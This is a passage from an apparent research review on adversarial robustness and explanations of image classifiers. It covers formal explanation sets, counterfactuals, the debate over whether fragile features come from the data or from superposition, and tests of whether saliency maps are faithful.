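For image networks, the main obstacle is having to test features one after another. Several features can each be safe to free alone but dangerous together, as in the OR classifier, so separate tests don't justify freeing them all at once. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, get around this by bounding the network with linear functions. For each rival label $i$, they compute a linear function that is never below the rival's lead over the predicted label for any allowed change. Let $b_i$ be the value of this function at the original image and $c_{ij}$ the most that changing feature $j$ can add to it. It is safe to free a whole set $A$ of features if

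$$b_i+\sum_{j\in A}c_{ij}\le 0\quad\text{for every rival label } i$$

The sum measures the worst combined effect of all the freed features. Finding the largest such set is a form of the knapsack problem, in which one packs as many items as possible without exceeding a weight limit. FAME quickly approximates the solution by first freeing the features that add least to the sum. It then recomputes the bounds, which are tighter when fewer features are undecided, and repeats the process.

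Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+, which succeeds Wu and colleagues' VeriX and uses an exact verifier. They used fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST digits, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, and for traffic signs, with a budget of 0.01. The table gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time to compute it.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
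|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME alone was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and gave shorter explanations on three. Its sets always guarantee the prediction, but the linear bounds exaggerate what an attacker can do, so some features may stay fixed unnecessarily. Running VeriX+ afterwards removed fewer than nine features on average. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME's sets were longer than those of VeriX+, which Boumazouza and colleagues' summary doesn't mention. They were also longer than the 243 features left after a single round of FAME, although further rounds should only free more.

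FAME also produced explanations for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, which Boumazouza and colleagues believe to be a first for such a complex network. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper, so explanations for deeper networks are further from minimal. Even for digits, a guarantee requires about 110 to 220 of the 784 pixels, which is a lot for a person to make sense of.

### Cheap attacks inside, expensive attacks outside

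A saliency map ranks features, while a sufficient set only includes or excludes them. Hsieh and colleagues connect these approaches with two tests of a set of relevant pixels. An attack that changes only pixels outside the set should need a large perturbation to succeed, which is the graded form of sufficiency described earlier. An attack that changes only pixels inside the set should succeed with a small one.

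These two aims can conflict. Under AND, changing a single feature is enough for an attack, which is the smallest number possible, but fixing that feature gives no protection because an attack can change any of the others instead. Under OR, fixing a single feature makes attacks outside it impossible, but attacks on that feature alone are impossible too. Hsieh and colleagues assume that the relevant features will do well on both tests, but whether they do depends on the network.

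To compare explanation methods, Hsieh and colleagues ranked the pixels of 100 random images by each method and took larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking. For each set, they used projected gradient descent to estimate the smallest $\ell_2$ attack that changes only pixels in the set and the smallest that changes only pixels outside it, and they reported the area under the resulting curve. The table includes leave-one-out, which blacks out one pixel at a time, and a method that learns a mask over the image. Greedy-AS, their own method, builds up the relevant set by optimising these same tests.

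| Ranking | ImageNet, outside (higher is better) | ImageNet, inside (lower is better) | MNIST, outside (higher is better) | MNIST, inside (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 27.13 | 45.53 | 88.00 | 91.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 26.01 | 46.28 | 85.98 | 91.97 |
| SHAP | 18.25 | 60.02 | 75.48 | 101.49 |
| Leave-one-out | 22.29 | 58.46 | 74.14 | 104.38 |
| Learned mask | 21.56 | 158.01 | 78.58 | 176.61 |
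| Random | 17.98 | 56.11 | 64.44 | 193.75 |
| Greedy-AS | 31.62 | 43.97 | 98.01 | 82.81 |

On ImageNet, outside attacks needed perturbations about 50% larger when the pixels with the largest gradients were fixed than when random pixels were fixed. Inside attacks on the high-gradient pixels needed perturbations about 19% smaller than inside attacks on random pixels. Ranking by gradient also beat random ranking on both tests for MNIST and for a classifier of Yahoo! Answers questions. In these networks, the most influential features are therefore both the easiest to attack and the most useful to protect, as in the linear model.

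Part of this agreement may come from the test itself. Projected gradient descent follows the gradient, so it may more easily find small perturbations that succeed as attacks among pixels that the gradient ranks highly. A stronger attack might narrow the differences. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that the gradient also does well because it doesn't need a reference value to represent a missing pixel.

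Other kinds of salience did worse. On ImageNet, attacks confined to the pixels chosen by SHAP, leave-one-out and the learned mask needed larger perturbations than attacks confined to random pixels, so being salient by removal or attribution evidently doesn't make a pixel a good target for a small attack. SHAP did best on a different test, in which Hsieh and colleagues replaced the top-ranked pixels with random values and measured how far the score fell. They suspect that SHAP picks out pixels that are vulnerable to perturbation but meaningless to people. Their own results are evidence against this for small perturbations, although SHAP's pixels could still be vulnerable to large ones. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues, however, reports a strong correlation between SHAP's scores and attack sets. The results may differ because those attack sets put no limit on the size of the perturbation.

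Hsieh and colleagues can also require the attack to produce a particular label, which helps explain why the network chose one label over another. For a handwritten "7", the pixels that count against a "9" are in the upper left, where extra strokes would close the loop, and those that count against a "2" are in the lower right, where a "2" would have a horizontal stroke.

### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

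An attack set shows what would have to be different for the label to change. People often want this from an explanation. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and they find one by looking for the closest input that gets the desired label.

An attacker looking for the smallest change that produces a particular label runs the same search, but often gets a pattern of noise that people can't interpret instead of a helpful explanation. If the two results are formally the same, it is puzzling that only one of them explains the label. The objection also applies to attack sets, since a list of pixels may meet every formal requirement for an explanation without helping anyone understand the label.

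Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this difference the explanatory divide. They consider two accounts of it by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions. The first is that the difference comes from the distance measure, because attacks usually spread tiny changes over many pixels, while a good explanation changes only a few things. Browne and Swift reply that single-pixel attacks change only one visible thing but still explain nothing. The second is that adversarial images are not possible in the real world. Browne and Swift point out that some still work after being printed and photographed.

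Browne and Swift's own answer is that the inputs differ in meaning, since an applicant understands what income is but the redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone. On this view, a better search method won't make pixel-level counterfactuals explanatory. Researchers would have to find learned features with a clear meaning inside the network and state the counterfactual in those terms. For instance, they could say that a picture labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. Browne and Swift concede that such units seem to be the exception. Other units have no clear meaning or respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

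Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, denies that the two are formally the same. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be labeled rightly or wrongly. A classifier that is always right would have no adversarial examples, but one could still sensibly answer what would turn its "3" into a "9". Freiesleben also notes a smaller difference, which is that an attack only has to be close enough to the original, while a counterfactual has to be as close as possible, or it may include changes that make no difference. If a loan counterfactual changed the applicant's gender as well as their income, gender would look like a cause of the refusal even if it had no effect. Attack sets avoid this problem because they are minimal.

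Freiesleben objects to Browne and Swift's account because adversarial examples and counterfactuals both occur with both kinds of data. An applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets, an attack that uses a meaningful feature. Other researchers have made counterfactual images that seem meaningful, and they did so without first finding concepts inside the network. Freiesleben argues that images produce so many adversarial examples because the training images cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images. The nearest input with a different label is therefore likely to be one that the network has not learned to handle.

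Freiesleben defines which inputs count as adversarial but doesn't say why some of them explain nothing. Browne and Swift address that question more directly. The false claim about pets is an adversarial example, yet the bank can learn something clear and useful about its model from it. Browne and Swift can account for this because the number of pets is a meaningful feature. They have more trouble with the counterfactual images, unless a change to many pixels can be meaningful when no single pixel is.

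Later work supports that possibility. In *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note that the usual gradient methods for making image counterfactuals tend to produce adversarial examples instead. They run an adversarial attack on a compact representation of the image rather than on its pixels, so that each step changes many pixels together and the result still looks like a digit or a face. This fits both Browne and Swift's emphasis on meaning and Freiesleben's point about inputs that the network has not learned to handle, because the search stays close to realistic images.

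*Counterfactual Training* (2026) treats a counterfactual as an adversarial example if the change is small enough, whether or not the network misclassifies the result. It uses these examples for adversarial training with almost no extra computation. The duality holds under either definition because sufficient sets and attack sets depend only on the network's predictions, not the true label. If the original prediction is wrong, changing the features in an attack set may correct it.

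An attack set guarantees that some change to its features alters the label if all other features stay the same, but it doesn't specify which change, and a person would need to know that to act on it. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore use formal counterfactuals, which also state the new values and which other features have to stay as they are. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1 or if $x_3$ is 1, and the input (1,0,0) gets a "no". The attack sets are {2} and {3}. One formal counterfactual changes $x_2$ to 1 and keeps $x_1$ at 1, which gives a "yes" whatever $x_3$ is. The other changes $x_3$ to 1, which gives a "yes" whatever $x_1$ and $x_2$ are.

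Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the features to change in a counterfactual are always the same as those in the attack sets. Computing a sufficient set for the changed input's new label gives the features to keep. For their small ReLU networks, the whole calculation took 0.3 seconds on average. A typical counterfactual changed one feature but had to keep 17 others unchanged.

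## Whether vulnerable features come from the data or from the network

The duality between sufficient sets and attack sets holds for any network, whatever made it vulnerable, but the other two positions depend on the cause. If the training data contain patterns that predict the label but can be reversed by a small attack, an accurate network will use them. Some of its salient features will then be fragile, and making it ignore them will reduce its accuracy. If the fragility comes from how a network learns or stores features, a different network could be just as accurate without being fragile, and its salient features could also be its robust ones.

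Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) distinguish reliance from sensitivity in *Discussion and Author Responses*, a reply to critics of the experiments with mislabelled images. A classifier relies on a feature that helps it label natural images, and an attack can manipulate this feature to cause a wrong label. But a classifier can also be sensitive to a quantity that is useless on natural images, if training happened to give that quantity a large weight. The gradient can be large in both cases, so a gradient map can't show which one applies.

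### Predictive patterns in the data

The strongest evidence that vulnerable features come from the data is that new networks learned to classify ordinary images from small adversarial changes alone. If those changes had exploited only the quirks of one network, the new networks would have learned nothing general from them. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated their rebuilt-image experiment using new networks of a different design and got the same results, so the images weren't simply passing on the first network's weights. Engstrom and colleagues found that networks became fairly robust after standard training on images rebuilt from a robust network. Standard ingredients of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, therefore can't be enough on their own to make networks vulnerable.

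Critics questioned whether the new networks had learned fragile features. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the attacks might leave faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out unrelated to the label. After the attack, the feature is 1.1 for a cat labeled "cat" and 0.9 for a cat labeled "dog", and a new network could learn from this small difference. Goh found that robust features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random labels.

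Leakage can't explain the version in which every dog is labeled "cat", because a network that learned from robust features there would mislabel ordinary test images. The mixtures of useful robust and useless fragile features that Goh described in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) can't explain it either. An attack would reverse only the useless part of such a mixture, so a new network would again learn the wrong label for the useful part. Since the new networks classified many ordinary images correctly, the attacks must have changed something useful.

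Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it still generalised to the original test set. Engstrom and colleagues explain this with a classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs. If it labels a horse on grass "frog", a new network can learn from that mistake to link green with frogs. They think this supports their view, since the new network learns only because the old one's features are useful. But a green background is clearly visible, so learning from wrong labels doesn't by itself show that the features are fragile. The conclusion that they are fragile also depends on the changes in the original experiment being small.

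### Attacks that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built attacks that exploit only the quirks of one network. An ordinary targeted attack on a network $f$ moves the image $x$ so as to lower the loss for a wrong label $t$. Nakkiran also trained ten other networks $f_i$ on the same data and required the attack to keep their predictions correct, by minimising

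$$L(f,x,t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,x,y)$$

where $y$ is the correct label. A change that reversed a feature shared by all the networks would lower the first term but raise the second. The attack therefore has to look for weaknesses peculiar to $f$.

Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with mislabelled images on CIFAR-10, relabelling each class as the next one. In the table, high accuracy on the correct labels means the new network learned from the attacks, and high accuracy on the shifted labels means it learned from the visible content.

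| Attack | Fools original network | Fools another network | New network's accuracy, correct labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, $\ell_\infty$ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_\infty$ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, $\ell_2$ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, $\ell_2$ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fooled the original network almost every time, but the new network learned nothing useful from them. Engstrom and colleagues accept the result and say they never meant to rule out such attacks. They also see it as confirming their account of why attacks transfer between networks, since the attacks that didn't transfer were also the ones from which the new network learned nothing. Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to produce these attacks, which suggests that ordinary attacks mostly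 exploit useful features. But an attacker with access to a network doesn't need an attack that works on others, so removing every useful fragile feature would still leave that network vulnerable.

A second example from Nakkiran has no fragile patterns in the data. The images are black or white squares with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as 1, a linear classifier can tell the squares apart even if an attacker moves every pixel by almost 0.9. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet on 10,000 squares until it fitted nearly all the labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel could alter almost every prediction. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, and became fragile later by bending its boundary around the mislabelled squares.

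Nakkiran also objects to Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful non-robust feature. Given any robust feature, such as the overall brightness of a square, one can define another function that has the same value on every image in the data but a completely different value after a slight change to the image. This function meets the definition, so every dataset has useful non-robust features. The important question is which functions a network learns, and that depends on its design and training as well as on the data. Engstrom and colleagues concede that perhaps only some network designs can learn the non-robust features that generalise.

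### Fragile features under other kinds of training

If a pattern is a real property of the images, it should be useful for more than one kind of training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used Ilyas and colleagues' method to rebuild images from the learned features of standard and robust networks, then trained new networks on these images with labels and with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to represent altered copies of an image similarly, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with natural images.

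On Tiny-ImageNet, images rebuilt from a standard network gave 64.5% of the usual accuracy with ordinary training but only 14.1% with a diffusion model. Images rebuilt from a robust network gave 88.0% and 86.1%. On CIFAR-10, the lowest percentage under any of the four methods was 30.7% for the fragile features and 79.1% for the robust ones. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the fragile features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training.

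Networks trained with labels still learned from the fragile patterns, so the experiment doesn't show that these patterns carry no information about the label. An image rebuilt from a standard network mostly resembles the unrelated image the procedure started from, and a method that never sees the label is unlikely to pick up the faint patterns on top of it. Still, the result limits the data view, because even if the patterns are in the data, how salient they become depends on the network's task.

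Li and colleagues also retested the networks trained on the robust features alone, using AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Under an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues reported. But under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, accuracy was only 0.23% for the least robust of the four training methods. Removing fragile patterns from the training images evidently doesn't prevent a network from becoming fragile in other ways.

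### Superposition

A network could also become fragile because it stores more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Researchers who study how networks work internally often treat each learned feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 neurons can have at most 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if most features are absent from most inputs, the layer can represent many more by letting their directions overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This causes interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates the features that overlap with it.

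Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

The matrix $W^\top W$ shows how strongly each input feature affects each reconstructed one. Without superposition, the row for the first feature is $(1,0,0,\dots)$, so only that feature affects its reconstruction. With superposition, the row is more like $(1,\epsilon,-\epsilon,\epsilon,\dots)$, where $\epsilon$ is a small overlap, so an attacker can change the first feature's reconstruction by changing unrelated features.

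Suppose a feature overlaps with a hundred others by 0.1 each. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.3 can shift the first feature's reconstruction, before the ReLU, by $0.3 + 100\times0.1\times0.3 = 3.3$, eleven times as much as without overlap. (Under an $\ell_2$ budget, overlap increases the shift by only a factor of $\sqrt2$.) The earlier classifier with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones had the same weights, and the attack did the same damage. But its weak features supplied two thirds of the original score, whereas the overlapping features supply no evidence. On a natural input, only a few of them are active and the interference stays small, so they are vulnerable without being salient by attribution.

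Elhage and colleagues varied how often features occurred, which controls how much superposition the network uses. As superposition formed, vulnerability to $\ell_2$ attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. More data would not remove this vulnerability, because overlapping features are the best solution for this network even with unlimited data. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks 80% as large as the input. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

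The correlation could also arise because a network with more features gives an attacker more features to exploit, whether or not they overlap. The measure of features per dimension, $\|W\|_F^2$ (the sum of the squared weights) divided by the number of dimensions, is also hard to apply to other networks. The toy network uses the same weights to compress and reconstruct the input, so their scale is meaningful, but in many ordinary networks one can rescale a layer's weights without changing any prediction.

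Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions and a stronger attack. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, but robustness improved more than that reduction alone would account for. The arrangement of the features therefore seems to matter as well as their number.

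In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) combined this toy network with the idea of robust and non-robust features. Of the 100 features, 30 were scaled to six times their normal size and 70 to a fifth of it. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels. On this account, superposition falls because robust training discards fragile features, leaving the network fewer to store. If so, a fall in superposition after adversarial training is weak evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability.

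This outcome was nearly inevitable, though. At the highest sparsity, about three large features are active at a time, each with a value of nearly 6, so a typical input has a length of about 10. The attack budget was a tenth of that, or about 1, and no small feature ever exceeded 0.2. We would expect the same result from Chalasani and colleagues' rule that training shrinks features weaker than the budget, although they proved it for classifiers.

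### Tests in larger networks

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity using a few active entries from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks of varying robustness for ImageNet. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the robust networks might be easier to reconstruct because they represent less detail.

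Gorton and Lewis also found that attacked images activated more dictionary entries than clean ones, as expected if attacks work through many overlapping features. In the last group of layers, the number was 2.8 times as high under projected gradient descent but almost unchanged under the single-step attack. They had no way to change superposition directly in a real network, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust.

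Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase superposition. They calculate each dictionary entry's share $p_i$ of the total activity and count the effective features as

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Ten equally active entries count as 10. If one entry has 91% of the activity and the other nine have 1% each, the ten together count as about 1.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

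In image networks with two classes to distinguish, adversarial training increased the number of features, at most doubling it. With ten classes, it often reduced the number, by up to 60%. Networks with few neurons lost features and wide ones gained them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the late ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and prunes features when it doesn't. Gorton and Lewis's result could fit this pattern, since ImageNet's thousand classes leave a ResNet-18 little spare capacity. The two papers also use different proxies for superposition, and both depend on how well the autoencoder recovers the real features.

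Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided autoencoders by looking at a classifier's final layer. Each class $c$ there has a known direction $w_c$, and the overlaps between these directions are easy to measure. In an artificial task, the label was the class with the most evidence in the input, and a linear layer $W_e$ compressed the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The best $\ell_2$ attack from class $j$ to class $k$ then changes the input in proportion to

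$$W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with average cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. An attack counted as successful only if it left the true class unchanged. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, its class directions were at right angles, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the final layer of vision transformers, a widely used type of image network. When an attack on a CIFAR-10 network turned a truck into a car, it also shifted the scores of unrelated classes. The correlation between these shifts and the overlaps between class directions was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Without any narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights made the network use fewer dimensions, and the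 correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference therefore shapes the attacks when there are too few dimensions for the classes. But attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, where the class directions didn't have to overlap, so interference in the final layer can't be their only cause.

The data also influence how a network arranges its features. In the artificial task, each network trained on independent features arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the features occurred together in a fixed pattern, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred. Transfer alone therefore does not show that attacks exploit useful but fragile features, since networks trained on similar data can share the same interference. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature can be robust in one arrangement and fragile in another.

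### Fragile parts of robust patterns

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* gives evidence for another kind of overlap, in which a fragile feature responds to a small part of a pattern that a robust feature also uses. The test used two networks, each trained on one of the two kinds of mislabelled images, which should have taught them mainly fragile features. The networks then classified images rebuilt so that only a robust network's features predicted the label. If fragile and robust features responded to separate patterns, the first network should have done no better than chance, and the second, which had learned to link robust features with the wrong labels, should have done worse.

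Both networks did better than chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, the network trained with random labels reached 21% to 23% on images rebuilt from robust networks, and the one trained with fixed targets reached 11% to 14%. On nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11%, the random-label network reached 24% to 31% and the fixed-target network 22% to 24%. The small margin over chance on CIFAR-10 suggests that shared patterns explain only some of what the networks learned.

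If a robust feature responds to a cat's face and a fragile one to its whiskers, the whisker pixels affect both. These features overlap because they belong to the same object, so a wider network wouldn't separate them. This differs from superposition, where unrelated features overlap because the network has too few dimensions to keep them apart. A saliency map that highlights the whisker pixels doesn't show which of the two features made them salient.

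### Why training favours many weak patterns

Data can also contain fragile patterns that a network doesn't need. Li and Li (2025) proved in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* that standard training can make a network rely on such patterns even when robust features alone would give almost perfect accuracy. In their model, images are made of patches, and each class has one robust pattern and one fragile pattern. The robust pattern is strong and appears in a few patches, like a cat's ears, while the fragile pattern is faint and appears in many, like the texture of fur. The fragile pattern is about as strong as the noise and the largest perturbation an attack may use.

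Let $\alpha_p$ and $\beta_p$ be the strengths of the robust and fragile patterns in patch $p$. The proof assumes that each $\alpha_p$ is much larger than each $\beta_p$, but that for some power $\tau\ge3$,

$$\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha_p^\tau \;\ll\; \sum_{\text{fragile patches}}\beta_p^\tau$$

The faint patterns must therefore be numerous enough to outweigh the strong ones even after raising the strengths to a high power. The network has two layers and a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero. Early in training, its weight $A$ on the robust pattern and its weight $B$ on the fragile one grow by roughly

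$$\Delta A \propto A^2\sum_{\text{robust patches}}\alpha_p^3, \qquad \Delta B \propto B^2\sum_{\text{fragile patches}}\beta_p^3$$

The pattern with the larger sum grows faster. Once it classifies the training images well, the loss is close to zero and the other pattern is very unlikely to catch up. In a simulation, Li and Li used one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen fragile patches of strength 1. The sums were 8 and 15, and standard training learned mainly the fragile pattern. With only five fragile patches, the sums would be 8 and 5, so by the same rule training would learn mainly the robust pattern.

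Adversarial training starts the same way. But once the network relies enough on the fragile pattern, the attack can cancel it, and the network stops increasing that pattern's weight. The robust pattern is too strong to cancel, so its weight keeps growing until it dominates. In the simulation, the change came after about 150 passes through the data. Li and Li proved that in their model, standard training ends with good clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, while adversarial training ends with good robust accuracy.

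In Tsipras and colleagues' model, by contrast, a classifier must use weak features to reach high clean accuracy. Li and Li's theorem shows that fragile patterns can come from the data while the network's dependence on them comes from training, so removing the dependence need not reduce accuracy. It also shows that superposition is not a necessary cause, because all the patterns in the model are at right angles and have enough room to stay that way. The theorem covers only small networks and single-step attacks. Larger networks showed the predicted shift from fragile to robust features on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (a collection of house numbers), but Li and Li had to use other trained networks to identify those features.

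### An experiment that would separate the views

In artificial settings, then, fragile patterns and lack of space can each make a network vulnerable without the other. To find out how much each contributes in a realistic network, one would have to vary them separately. Researchers could plant known fragile patterns in one copy of an image collection and leave them out of another, then train networks on each copy with and without enough space to keep features apart. The combinations in which only one cause is present would be the most informative:

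| Training data | Space in the network | If fragile patterns are the main cause | If superposition is the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| With fragile patterns | Enough for all features | Vulnerable | Robust |
| Without fragile patterns | Too little | Robust | Vulnerable |

It is hard to vary how much space a network has for features without changing anything else. A wider layer may learn more features, and a narrower one may lose accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were 89.3% accurate with ten dimensions but only 58.7% with two. Bereska and colleagues propose redesigning a network's neurons to discourage overlap between features and then measuring robustness. For a fair comparison, the networks would need equal clean accuracy and the same useful features. Training should also stop before the networks fit mislabelled images, since Nakkiran's experiment with squares shows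 that fitting such images can by itself make a network fragile.

Researchers should also compare gradients with attributions on clean images. If a network relies on the planted patterns, they will contribute to its correct predictions and have substantial attributions. If it is only sensitive to interference, the features responsible may have large gradients but contribute little to those predictions. In that case, removing the interference would make the network more robust without reducing its accuracy.

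## Whether a robust network's saliency map shows what the network uses

A pixel can have a large gradient and still contribute little to a prediction, so a clear saliency map isn't necessarily an accurate one. Researchers claim that the maps of robust networks are perceptually aligned, meaning that they look to people like meaningful parts of the image, and that they are faithful, meaning that they highlight what the network uses. If a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map would highlight the grass, even though a map that highlighted the cow would look more sensible to people. Etmann and colleagues measured alignment by comparing a map with the image, so their results bear only on the first claim. Faithfulness is harder to test because one would need to know in advance which pixels the network uses.

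### Retraining on the top and bottom pixels

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested faithfulness indirectly, by asking whether high-ranked pixels carry more information about the label than low-ranked ones. Their test has four steps:

1. Train a network, then rank the pixels of every image by the size of the gradient of the predicted label's score.
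2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of the pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first:

$$D(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k)$$

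If new networks reach 70% accuracy on the top pixels and 60% on the bottom ones, the score is 10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients are more informative. Shah and colleagues took the idea of retraining from Hooker and colleagues, who had tested only the top-ranked pixels. Retraining matters because a network that has seen only whole images may fail on masked ones just because they are unfamiliar.

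Standard ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes, had negative scores whenever the test kept less than 40% of the pixels. Standard fully connected networks with two hidden layers did no better than a random ranking at most values of $k$ on Fashion-MNIST, though they passed on SVHN. Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and larger training budgets raised the scores. On SVHN, with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the standard network. The results were similar when Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the gradient of the loss instead.

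The test measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may differ from what the original network used. Shah and colleagues assume that networks of the same design learn similar classifiers. The new network's input also shows which pixels are missing, and this pattern could reveal the label if the map traces the object's outline, as a robust network's map tends to do. Some of the robust networks' advantage might come from these outlines.

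### A dataset with a known answer

To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the information about the label was. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other, the null block, always contains the same kind of square pattern of lines and contains no information about the label. The digit is on top in half the images.

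Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy on this task. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so neither kind of network needed it. The standard networks' gradients still highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the standard gradient marks places where the digit appears in other images, which they called feature leakage. To test this, they made a second version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Standard networks trained on this version had gradients that highlighted the digit but not the null block. The blocks had the same contents as before, so the variation in the digit's position must have caused the leakage.

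The leaked gradient reflects a real response to small changes in the null block. A standard network has this response because a digit could have appeared there, and an attacker could exploit it. The null block is therefore salient when measured by the gradient, but not when measured by the effect of removing it. In the robust networks, the two measures agree.

### Why features leak

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. An input consists of $d$ blocks, and its label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains the signal $y u^*$, where $u^*$ is a fixed pattern. Every block also contains a little noise, and the blocks in the second half contain only noise. The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and an unlimited number of neurons. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges,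 it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin, which here means the largest worst-case score for the correct label. Shah and colleagues proved that there is such a classifier whose gradient has the same size in every block of the first half and is zero in the second half. This gradient distinguishes the blocks that can contain the signal from those that can't, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a given input. The theorem doesn't establish whether other classifiers with the same margin also have this problem.

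In an experiment with ten blocks of one number each and no noise, a standard network's gradient was equally large on all five numbers that could carry the signal, as the theorem describes. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 0.35 had a large gradient only on the number that actually carried the signal.

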